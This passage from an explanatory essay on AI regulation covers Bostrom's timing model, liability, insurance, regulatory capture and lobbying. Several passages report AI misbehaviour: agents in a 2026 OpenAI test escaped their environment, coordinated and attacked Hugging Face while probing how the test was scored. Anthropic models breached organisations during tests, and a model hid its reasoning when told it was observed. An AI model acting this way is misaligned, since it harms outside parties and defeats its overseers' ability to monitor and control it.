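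(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Until that point, another year of safety work saves more lives than are lost to the delay. After it, the delay loses more lives than the work saves. Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 2.5 percent, because a constant rate of one in 40 gives an average of 40 remaining years. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a fifth each year. The formula then gives a wait of about three years, with a risk of nearly 10 percent at launch.

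But 2.5 percent is far too high for the near future. It would mean about 200 million deaths a year, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. Real death rates start low and rise as people age, so Barnett's 0.7 percent is much closer for delays of a few years. With 0.7 percent in the same formula, the wait grows to almost nine years and the risk at launch drops below 3 percent. Nine years is a little too long, because the people now alive would by then be dying at a somewhat higher rate. Still, an argument for haste based on Bostrom's basic model depends heavily on the 2.5 percent figure.

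Bostrom does not treat the results as a policy. He lists ways in which a pause could go wrong, several of which belong under q. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help. Badly designed rules may fill safety teams' time with paperwork instead of work that reduces risk. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, complained that it assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems and that people would quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse all things considered, but that he thought it worth studying as part of a more complicated view.

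Bostrom also says that older people should want superintelligence sooner, other things being equal, because they have less time to wait. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, rejects the case for speed in *Full speed ahead* and calls it abhorrent in present circumstances. He worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He and Bostrom disagree more about the size of the starting risk than about the value of a long life.

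People on different sides of this dispute partly agree about when a delay would be most useful. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI-capable systems exist, when researchers can test them directly, and many of his models favour a pause of months or a few years at that point. Kokotajlo, who is far more worried than Barnett, guessed that a one-year pause around when AGI arrives would have about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. If they are right, a late, short pause has a much better ratio of a to c than an early, long one.

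### Are the two errors equally bad?

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, thinks people around her worry far too much about over-regulation. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (November 2026), she called the stakes of over-regulating AI "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulating it. She added that bad regulation will very often just slow AI down by accident, which she does not consider the worse mistake.

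Barnett's own numbers support her on the relative size of the two errors. If a catastrophe is coming and a one-year pause would have prevented it, failing to pause loses 100 points. If no catastrophe is coming, an unnecessary pause loses 0.7. The first error is about 140 times as bad, which is a reason to accept many false alarms, though not an unlimited number. The comparison does not show whether a given pause would prevent the catastrophe.

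Grace's point about accidental slowing is weaker. It holds for a rule that slows every developer but not for one that binds only the careful ones, which is why the formula needs a separate term for backfire. She says bad regulation will "very often" mean slowing, which allows for exceptions, but the reader has to judge how likely an exception is for a particular rule.

Opponents reply that over-regulation is a grave error too. Besides the early deaths that Barnett counts, some fear lasting stagnation. That would change the comparison, because a permanent ban would deprive existing people of nearly everything that a successful AGI could have given them. On Bostrom's assumption of 1,400-year lives, and with a starting risk of 5 percent, a 1 percent chance that a one-year pause never ends adds about 0.9 points to the expected loss from pausing, which is more than the loss from the year's delay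 itself.

So Grace's view depends on her further claim that people who stopped AI would very probably start again. She compares someone who fears a permanent halt to a person on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as good as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it for ever. Critics who think governments rarely repeal their mistakes will be less confident. Whether a pause would end depends on political institutions, so we can't settle it by comparing the sizes of the two errors.

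A few people rank the outcomes differently. Rudi C commented on Tabarrok's post that human extinction would be better than a stagnant totalitarian state, and that those pushing for totalitarianism had never lived under it. Wei Dai replied that his parents had, and arguably he had too. He supported a pause partly because he expected AGI to make totalitarianism more likely. Anyone who shares Rudi C's ranking could reasonably consider over-regulation the worse error, but only if the regulation made such a state more likely than unregulated AI would.

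### Who has to prove what?

Cochrane wants anyone who proposes a rule to document the problem first, and many people in AI policy agree. In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, opposes pauses and nearly all AI regulation. He rejects measures to protect workers from AI partly because "today, there is no problem we can perceive". In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ball took the prospect of superintelligence seriously but thought most proposals for governing it were premature and could lock in poor outcomes.

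*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects similar demands for evidence. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, he said the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that lawmakers should not change existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. Seventeen researchers proposed that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

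Casper and colleagues reply that much of this evidence will never appear unless governments require it, because companies hold it and have reasons to keep it private. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, began threatening some users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers in documents that an opponent could use in court. A clean record may also be weak evidence of safety when the worst accidents are rare. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

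They therefore distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. The three researchers accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they see the same lack of understanding as a reason to adopt process rules that make developers register their models, assess risks, report incidents and allow outside checks.

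The formula can put a value on such information even if it makes nobody safer directly. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the starting risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 20 percent, and that a government is considering a one-year pause with the same chances of success and backfire as the rule in the table. After subtracting 0.7 points for the delay, the pause loses 0.62 points if the risk is 1 percent and gains 0.9 if it is 20 percent. A government that cannot tell which is true should pause, for an average gain of 0.14 points. If developers' reports revealed the true risk, the government could pause only when the risk was 20 percent, and the average gain would rise to 0.45 points. The information is therefore worth 0.31 points, as much as avoiding more than five months of delay. The reports could prevent an unnecessary pause, so opponents of a pause also have a reason to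 want them.

Real reports would reveal less than that, and officials might ignore them. Casper and colleagues also understate what could go wrong. The downside they mention of requiring companies to register large models is that some will do unnecessary paperwork, which they call "practically negligible" beside the risks of AI. But paperwork could crowd out safety work, as Bostrom worries, and registration could make a model look safer than it is. Casper and colleagues admit that reporting duties can lead to heavier regulation later, but only, they say, if the information persuades policymakers to act. A public-choice economist would doubt that information is what persuades policymakers. Even so, keeping the government ignorant is an odd remedy, since lobbyists can influence an ignorant official at least as easily as an informed one.

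The historical part of their case is less convincing. They invite readers to guess which of several statements came from recent opponents of AI regulation and which from people who cast doubt on the dangers of tobacco and fossil fuels, and the statements do sound alike. They also report that five of the seventeen researchers who called for a high standard of evidence had company ties that they did not disclose in the article. Both facts are good reasons to check who is asking for proof. But demands for proof sound the same when the danger turns out to be imaginary, and the dangers of tobacco and climate change turned out to be real.

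Some critics of regulation want much of the same information. *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (prof serious, 2026), by a chartered engineer who blogs under a pseudonym, argues that rules based on speculative harms can entrench mistaken assumptions, protect established companies and obstruct the experiments needed to understand the risk. The engineer wants society to invest in the technical capacity to observe what happens, detect new harms and intervene quickly. This is close to what Casper and colleagues want from process rules. The remaining disagreement is whether anyone can observe what happens inside an AI company without a legal right to look, and whether intervention after the first evidence of harm would come soon enough.

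How much proof a rule needs should depend on how much people would lose from it and how easily a government can undo it. By Barnett's reckoning, a one-year pause has to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile, while a reporting duty would need to achieve only a small fraction of that. The standard should also be the same for both sides. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, say it is not meaningful to estimate the probability of catastrophe from AGI because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. There are also no past data on a technology that ends ageing, so a critic who dismisses catastrophe as speculative should also dismiss the 1,400-year lives and most of Barnett's 0.7 points. The loss from a year's delay would then be whatever existing AI, and modest improvements on it, could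 be expected to do for people in that year.

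## Could markets, liability and insurance contain the risk instead?

Most critics of AI regulation still want some restraint on the companies. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, call the usual alternative "Let the Market Handle It" and cite the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, who favours "permissionless innovation". Under this approach, government would enforce existing laws, encourage voluntary standards, and leave any further restraint to customers, owners, courts and insurers. Whether a new rule leaves people worse off depends on how well these groups would restrain the companies without it.

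### Customers, reputation and share prices

A company that sells a dangerous product may lose its customers. *Liability for Accidents* (2005), by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, sets out when that threat is enough to make companies careful. If buyers can see how risky each company's product is, they treat the expected harm to themselves as part of the price, and companies take the right amount of care even if courts never make them pay. But if buyers know only the average risk across the industry, a company that spends more on safety can't charge more for it, because buyers can't tell its product from the others. In Shavell's model, every company then spends nothing on care.

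In both cases the people at risk are the buyers. But customers have much less reason to punish a developer for endangering people who never bought its model, such as the patients in the hospital example.

Concern for reputation gives developers a little more reason to prevent accidents than sales alone, because investors, recruits and the public also notice accidents. Yet one developer's accident can damage every developer's reputation. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, compares a serious AI accident to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which hurt the whole industry. Each developer would bear only part of that damage, so each has too little reason to prevent it. Competition can also outweigh a company's concern for its reputation. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing,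 which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. But American regulators had certified the plane, so the case is evidence against relying on regulators as well as on reputation.

Owners are supposed to supply the foresight that customers lack, as in Tabarrok's example of the retiring farmer. But if investors think the first company to build AGI will dominate the economy, they will pay more for shares in the company that looks likely to get there first, so their foresight encourages speed. Owners will take account of harm to outsiders, like the neighbour's poisoned well, only if the outsiders can make the company pay for it.

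### Shavell's test

Let x be what a company spends on precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident after that spending, and h the harm an accident does. Society does best when the company chooses the x that makes

x + p(x) × h

as small as possible. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes faces exactly the same sum, so it makes the same choice. The court needs to know neither the chance of an accident nor the best precaution. It only has to measure the harm afterwards. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, counts this as an advantage over a tax on risky activity, since officials could set the tax only by estimating the expected harm in advance. The advantage is considerable for frontier AI, because nobody knows the risk.

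Liability has weaknesses too. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability makes better use of knowledge than regulation does. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, observe that the people who understand AI best are overwhelmingly those who build and sell it, and that much of what they know is proprietary. It usually makes sense to let the better-informed party choose the precautions and pay for its mistakes. But a developer that knows more than the government can still know too little. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers who tested OpenAI's Astra found that it could tell it was in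 a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it someone was reading. A developer in that position has to weigh a risk that neither it nor the government can measure. Developers' better knowledge is a stronger argument against rules on how to train a model than against the process rules that Casper and colleagues want.

A company's limited ability to pay weakens the case for relying on liability. Suppose a company worth $500 billion is developing a model that could cause an accident costing $5 trillion. The company could choose to take no special precautions, to do basic testing, or to keep the model fully contained until it has finished much longer tests. The figures below are invented and are in billions of dollars. Each total is the cost of the precaution plus the expected loss from an accident.

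| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Chance of accident | Total for society | Total for the company | Total if victims win 30% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 10 | 3 |
| Basic testing | 2 | 1% | 52 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Full containment | 12 | 0.5% | 37 | 14.5 | 12.75 |

Full containment is best for society, but the company will choose basic testing because it cannot lose more than $500 billion and so weighs only a tenth of the harm in its decision. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". Its owners would choose full containment only if they stood to lose more than $2 trillion.

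The $500 billion is what the owners could lose, and that prospect deters them, but the victims might receive far less. A company's shares could become worthless after a disaster, and the leading developers have little profit from which to pay damages. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) puts Anthropic's losses from 2021 to 2025 at between $10 billion and $15 billion, and OpenAI's expected loss for 2026 at about $14 billion. If the accident killed everybody, nobody would be left to sue. The developer's own staff would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful, but only to protect a few thousand lives rather than eight billion.

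As a partial remedy, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages after a small accident that could easily have been an enormous one. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. This works only if small accidents come first and juries can judge how close those accidents came to disaster.

Even a company that could pay the whole $5 trillion might not have to. Strict liability makes a company pay for any harm it causes, but courts mainly reserve it for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Otherwise they usually apply negligence, under which a company pays only if it took too little care. If courts accept full containment as careful enough, a company that spends the $12 billion owes nothing after an accident. It will therefore go ahead with a model worth $20 billion to itself and its customers, although the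 total cost to society is $37 billion. Shavell shows that negligence allows too much risky activity in this way even when everyone takes care.

### Who would sue OpenAI?

The table's last column shows that if victims win only 30 percent of the time, the company does best to take no precautions. In this example, it stops testing once victims' chance of winning falls below 40 percent.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how a company might escape liability, but also how it might be held liable. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they got out of their closed environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face's systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought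 the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. Liability handles this kind of harm fairly well, because the victim could eventually name a defendant that could afford to pay for damage on this scale. But Hugging Face is a technology company, and OpenAI investigated itself and published the result. A hospital attacked by an anonymous criminal using a downloaded model would have neither advantage. Gabriela Ramos, who welcomes a slowdown but distrusts companies' oversight of themselves, writes in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong* that the episode raises fundamental questions about accountability, liability and redress.

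Liability is again cheaper to run, though not by much here. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, points out that officials ordinarily check whether people comply with a rule whether or not any harm has occurred, while courts look into negligence only after an accident. That saves a great deal when there are millions of drivers, but much less when there are only a handful of frontier developers. Suppose inspecting five developers costs $100 million altogether. In the example, moving one company from basic testing to full containment saves society $15 billion, so the inspections would be worth their cost if they had better than a 1-in-150 chance of getting one company to make that change.

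Together, Shavell's considerations favour liability for the ordinary harms of AI and regulation for the catastrophic ones. He reached a similar conclusion about existing law, that liability should mainly control typical accidents and regulation should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), concludes that neither method is always better and that using both is generally best. Regulators set the wrong standard because they lack information, and liability gives too little incentive to take care because injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay full damages. Regulation can therefore set a minimum standard, while liability gives companies that ought to do more a reason to exceed it.

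In Shavell's analysis, regulators lack information but are not self-interested. A public-choice economist would object that real regulators are self-interested, which strengthens the case for liability over regulation. But liability also depends on government. Legislatures write liability law and judges apply it, so an industry that can weaken a safety rule can also lobby for a cap on damages.

### Insurance

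Insurance might cover the difference between what a company could lose and the harm it could do. Suppose the law makes the company in the table buy cover for $3 trillion of harm, and the insurer can see which precautions it takes. A premium equal to the expected payout would be $60 billion with no precautions, $30 billion with basic testing and $15 billion with full containment. With the cost of the precautions added, the company's total cost would be $60 billion, $32 billion and $27 billion. Full containment would be its cheapest choice without any official prescribing it.

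If the insurer cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, it will charge them all the same premium. An insured company then saves money by taking no precautions, when without insurance it would have done basic testing. This is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will pay. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's checks prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

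Trout cites some insurers that have enforced safety codes, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter regulation of their customers. Others have underpriced their policies to win business, or have encouraged customers to comply only on paper and hide information. Trout thinks insurers can do the most good where other pressures on a company to be safe are weak, which means catastrophes that hit people who are not the company's customers. Frontier AI fits this description. Trout adds that safety research is expensive and also benefits rivals, that developers are racing for market share, and that founders in a young industry tend to be overconfident.

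Whether insurers would realise this potential depends on the companies they cover, the kind of risk, the kind of insurer and the structure of the insurance market. Trout doubts that an ordinary market would do it and recommends a narrow legal mandate instead. A single specialised insurer would cover a few major developers, and only for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally the developers would own the insurer together, as a mutual, so that each had a financial reason to worry about the others' recklessness. The mandate would rule out "pure captives", insurers owned by the company they cover, because they don't pass the risk to anybody else. Trout also finds that insurance works best if the law makes one party liable without proof of fault.

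This is a serious proposal, but it would hardly leave the matter to the market, because a legislature would have to require the insurance, define the liability and accept a monopoly. A sole insurer would share some of the faults that Wolf found in sole public agencies, because its policyholders could not switch to a competitor. Trout does not compare the scheme in depth with licensing. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but says the company did not finance the research.

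The insurer can also run out of money. In the example, it has to be able to pay $3 trillion. If it has only $300 billion, it too will disregard most of the harm and charge too little. It would never pay a claim for human extinction, so a premium based only on expected claims can't include that risk.

Insurers might also refuse to cover AI risk. Hadfield and Freedman say that insurers cannot price it until governments set clear liability standards. (Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes government-licensed private verifiers of AI safety.) Insurers have refused to cover new products before. Epstein recounts in *Products Liability* that in 1976 the American government's effort to obtain vaccine for a mass immunisation campaign against swine flu stalled because drug companies could not get comprehensive liability insurance. If the law required developers to have insurance before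 training a frontier model, and nobody would sell it, insurers would in effect impose a pause. A critic who distrusts officials might prefer this to a pause imposed by an agency, but the public would lose the same models.

### Would private companies move at the right speed?

Liability and insurance mostly affect how carefully a company works. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, considers how quickly companies adopt a powerful technology. In its model, a new technology raises productivity growth in many industries but might also do great damage, and society learns more about the danger over time. It is best to adopt the technology slowly at first, then speed up if the danger looks small. When the possible damage is proportional to the productivity gains, a technology that improves faster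 should be adopted more slowly, because a mistake would do more damage.

In the model, private companies adopt the technology too fast whenever they bear only part of the damage. Applying the same rule to every industry helps but usually isn't enough, because the danger differs between industries.

The model supports the first premise of the case against regulation, that companies left alone take too much risk, but does not address the others. Like the model of two racing developers, it compares companies with an ideal planner, which Acemoglu and Lensman assume is competent. A real legislature might allow too much in one industry and forbid too much in another. The case for a slow start is also weaker if, as Koopman and Frazier argue, people learn about the danger mainly by using the technology.

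### What AI companies did in 2026

AI companies have restrained themselves more than the simple theory predicts. OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic announced at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. OpenAI's pause in its biggest training run was expensive, and in late September the Associated Press reported that the company had also paused training of its latest models. No law ordered either pause. OpenAI has also put off selling shares to the public this year while it works on safety, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*.

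They happened in a market that governments were already regulating, though. California and the European Union already required developers to report some serious incidents. The American government had also intervened. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of one of its own models after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. Companies may behave better when they know that a government is watching and might do more.

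They also learned from an accident, which is how Cochrane expects AI to become safer. But the Hugging Face attack alarmed the industry and was still small enough to leave time for corrections, and nobody can count on the next accident doing both.

Companies can also easily withdraw voluntary commitments. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped that promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company is therefore no longer committed to pausing in a close race, when a pause would set it back most and the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

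Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI race to a situation in which each side does better by being selfish whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Two AI companies might therefore race even if both would prefer a joint slowdown. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. He added, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He may be wrong about the risk, but if he is right, neither Anthropic's customers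 nor its owners have stopped it from developing a technology that dangerous.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for help with the dilemma in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He gave two reasons for alarm, which The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) quotes at length. One was the attack on Hugging Face. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI was helping to build its own successors. He proposed that:

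- independent evaluators should work inside each leading company, with office space, access badges and company laptops
- leading companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress
- democratic governments should seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, and find ways to verify that each side complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This self-regulation is useful because it directly addresses the knowledge problem. But the evaluators can only watch and report, and a company that admits them voluntarily can presumably send them away again. An agreement on speed is harder to reach without the government. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so Amodei wanted Washington to mediate or at least enable the discussions.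 Altman thought companies need not wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Critics suspect the companies mainly want rules that would protect them from competitors.

In *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, Howell (2026) argues that the leaders of AI companies should look for solutions themselves and stop passing the problem to politicians. Bronwyn Howell studies technology regulation at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, and at Victoria University of Wellington. Her argument is a fair reply to a chief executive who calls for safety laws while neglecting precautions that his own company could already take. But it does not solve the prisoner's dilemma, because a company that slows itself down cannot make its rivals slow down too.

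American conservatives disagree about what should be done instead of regulation. Townhall criticizes Amodei's essay for not mentioning product liability. It argues that audits cost a start-up about as much as a large company, while liability grows with the harm a product causes. But liability effectively stops growing once the harm exceeds the company's value, because the company can't pay more than it is worth.

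Joel Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, rejects the hands-off approach in *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026), a Washington Examiner essay. He writes that conservatives have long passed laws to protect families, wages and national security when markets failed to, and that lawmakers who waited to regulate social media let a few companies entrench their power. Much of his evidence concerns chatbots' effects on children and on politics. Parents who know which chatbot their child used can sue its maker, and the maker can usually afford to pay, so these are among the harms that liability handles best. His argument applies better to the national security dangers he also mentions, but even for those he asks only for clear rules on transparency, accountability and fair access, not for heavy regulation or a pause. A company that followed Howell's advice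 would already partly meet those rules.

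## Would AI companies shape the rules to suit themselves?

In May 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. *Rules for Robots*, a paper from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, lists him and Microsoft, then OpenAI's biggest investor, among those in the industry calling for regulation at the time. Many economists distrust such calls because a company that asks for a rule may expect it to hurt competitors more than itself.

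### Concentrated gains and dispersed costs

The Chicago economist George Stigler gave the classic reason for this distrust in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, and that governments design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit.

Suppose a licensing rule would keep new companies from selling AI models. It would raise one developer's profits by $300 million a year and cost 100 million users $5 each. The users would lose $500 million altogether, so the rule would do more harm than good. But the developer can afford to spend millions on lobbyists to get it, while a user who spent an hour reading the bill would lose more than $5 worth of time. The rule could pass without anyone being corrupt or stupid, because a politician who refuses the developer makes a well-funded enemy and earns hardly any thanks from the users.

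Stigler thought a powerful industry would usually prefer control over entry to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it. The American board that regulated airlines, created in 1938, had not let in any new major carriers by the time he wrote. A licence to train frontier models could similarly protect its holders from new competitors.

Companies outside the AI industry can use the state against it too. In Stigler's main example, railways wanted to limit competition from trucks, which were taking their freight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, predicts similar pressure from schools, hospitals, lawyers and media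 companies. It describes technology companies as remarkably unlikely to lobby for barriers against competitors.

Stigler's evidence was mixed. Across the states, truck weight limits followed the interests of railways and farmers fairly well. His figures on when states began to license occupations were much weaker, and more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, lists his claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule" first among the article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist (2022) summarises a milder version from the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still suit big companies, as when the cost of proving that a drug is safe falls hardest on small firms. An AI company could therefore gain from a rule without everybody else losing.

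### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations. He was surprised that some companies wanted to keep expensive rules. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers provide money.

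The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety campaigners as the Baptists and leading developers as the bootleggers, though it accepts that many of the campaigners are sincere. The developers have a motive to limit competition, since the lead in AI has alternated among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. Regulation may help them do so, because paperwork costs much the same for every company and so weighs more on smaller ones. A $10 million safety case adds 1 percent to the cost of a billion-dollar training run but doubles the cost of a $10 million project.

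An AI company can be both Baptist and bootlegger if its founders fear the technology and would also profit from the rule. Outsiders can then learn more by asking whom the rule would bind, and at what cost, than by arguing about the company's motives.

Companies can also shape a rule because officials need their help to write it. The American aviation regulator, for example, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 Max. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) cites a current or former congressional staffer who said that arguing with AI companies over technical details is like arguing with the military over its own statistics, because the companies know far more and can always produce new figures.

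People who move between government and industry take knowledge and loyalties with them. Wei and colleagues describe how Cédric O, a former high-level French official and known critic of the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt it from requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Officials who hope for a job in industry may be lenient with a future employer even if nobody offers them a bribe. But banning all moves between the two would leave regulators with few people who know where to look for problems, and make them more dependent on what companies choose to tell them.

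### Rules that exclude rivals and rules that bind nobody

In public debate, "capture" usually means a rule so strict that only big companies can meet it, but the same incentives can also produce a rule that is too weak. In the hospital example, the company knows exactly how much it would save by lobbying successfully against a testing requirement, while the patients who would be harmed without testing do not yet know that it will happen to them.

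These two kinds of capture need different remedies. Lawmakers can keep a rule from shutting out competitors by exempting small companies, keeping fixed costs low and giving officials little discretion to refuse a licence. They can keep a rule from being ineffective by giving the regulator its own technical staff, protecting whistleblowers, publishing officials' meetings with companies and setting penalties high enough to matter to a large company. These remedies can conflict. An exemption for small companies keeps the market open, but it may let a small company train a dangerous model without any tests.

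Wei and colleagues asked experts which kind they feared. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with specialists from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, mostly in the United States. They did not invite anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Most interviewees worried that companies would get weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that companies would try to build regulatory barriers. One said AI companies did not yet have enough of a business to protect. The other said that such barriers hardly matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

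The experts also chose the channels of influence that they thought mattered most:

| Channel | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
| --- | --- |
| Setting the agenda, by steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing information, for example by withholding details of models | 9 |
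| Influence over the media | 7 |
| The high status of people in the industry | 7 |

Most interviewees in the study did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. These were the views of a small group of well-placed people before any law on general-purpose AI was in force in the United States or Europe. Some of their reasons are out of date. For example, AI companies now have large revenues to protect.

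*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were shaping the public debate and evading the law. "Regulation stifles innovation" was among the arguments that most often accompanied them, though an argument can suit a company and still be right. The count reflects what journalists reported, not how often companies succeeded in shaping the rules. It also includes disputed readings of copyright and labour law, which may be illegal or unfair without influencing any regulator.

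### What the companies spend

Lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (Axios, 2026) reports from the companies' filings that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, more than any other big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), though Meta also lobbies on many issues besides AI.

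These sums don't show what the companies got. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a filing shows neither whether a company supported a particular clause nor whether the lobbying changed a decision. A company's aim can be hard to judge even when the topic is known. For example, OpenAI discussed antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. Developers might need that protection to warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models, but they could also use it to agree on prices.

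The companies and their leaders spent far more on the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, a network with money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supports light national regulation and opposes differing state rules. Public First, which Anthropic partly funds, wants stricter rules. Groups that wanted stronger safeguards had spent about $39 million and Leading the Future about $34 million, according to CNBC's count of official filings up to 20 October, cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. After the vote, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported totals of at least $54 million for Leading the Future and, by Public First's own account, more than $63 million for Public First.

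Both sides of the debate over AI regulation spent money on these elections, although Infobae quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for secure AI, as saying that all the money is on the side of no regulation. Public First outspent Leading the Future in the most expensive contest, a New York primary, putting $15 million behind Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and he lost. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but many of Leading the Future's were in safe seats.

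Anthropic is paying for a large part of the campaign to regulate AI companies, which is the most worrying fact for anyone who fears regulatory capture. Its money may help pass a law that the public needs, but it may also give politicians and campaigners a reason not to ask for anything the company would reject.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

California has tried both a demanding AI safety bill and a mild one. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the demanding one, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. After it was vetoed, he introduced the milder SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Both bills covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

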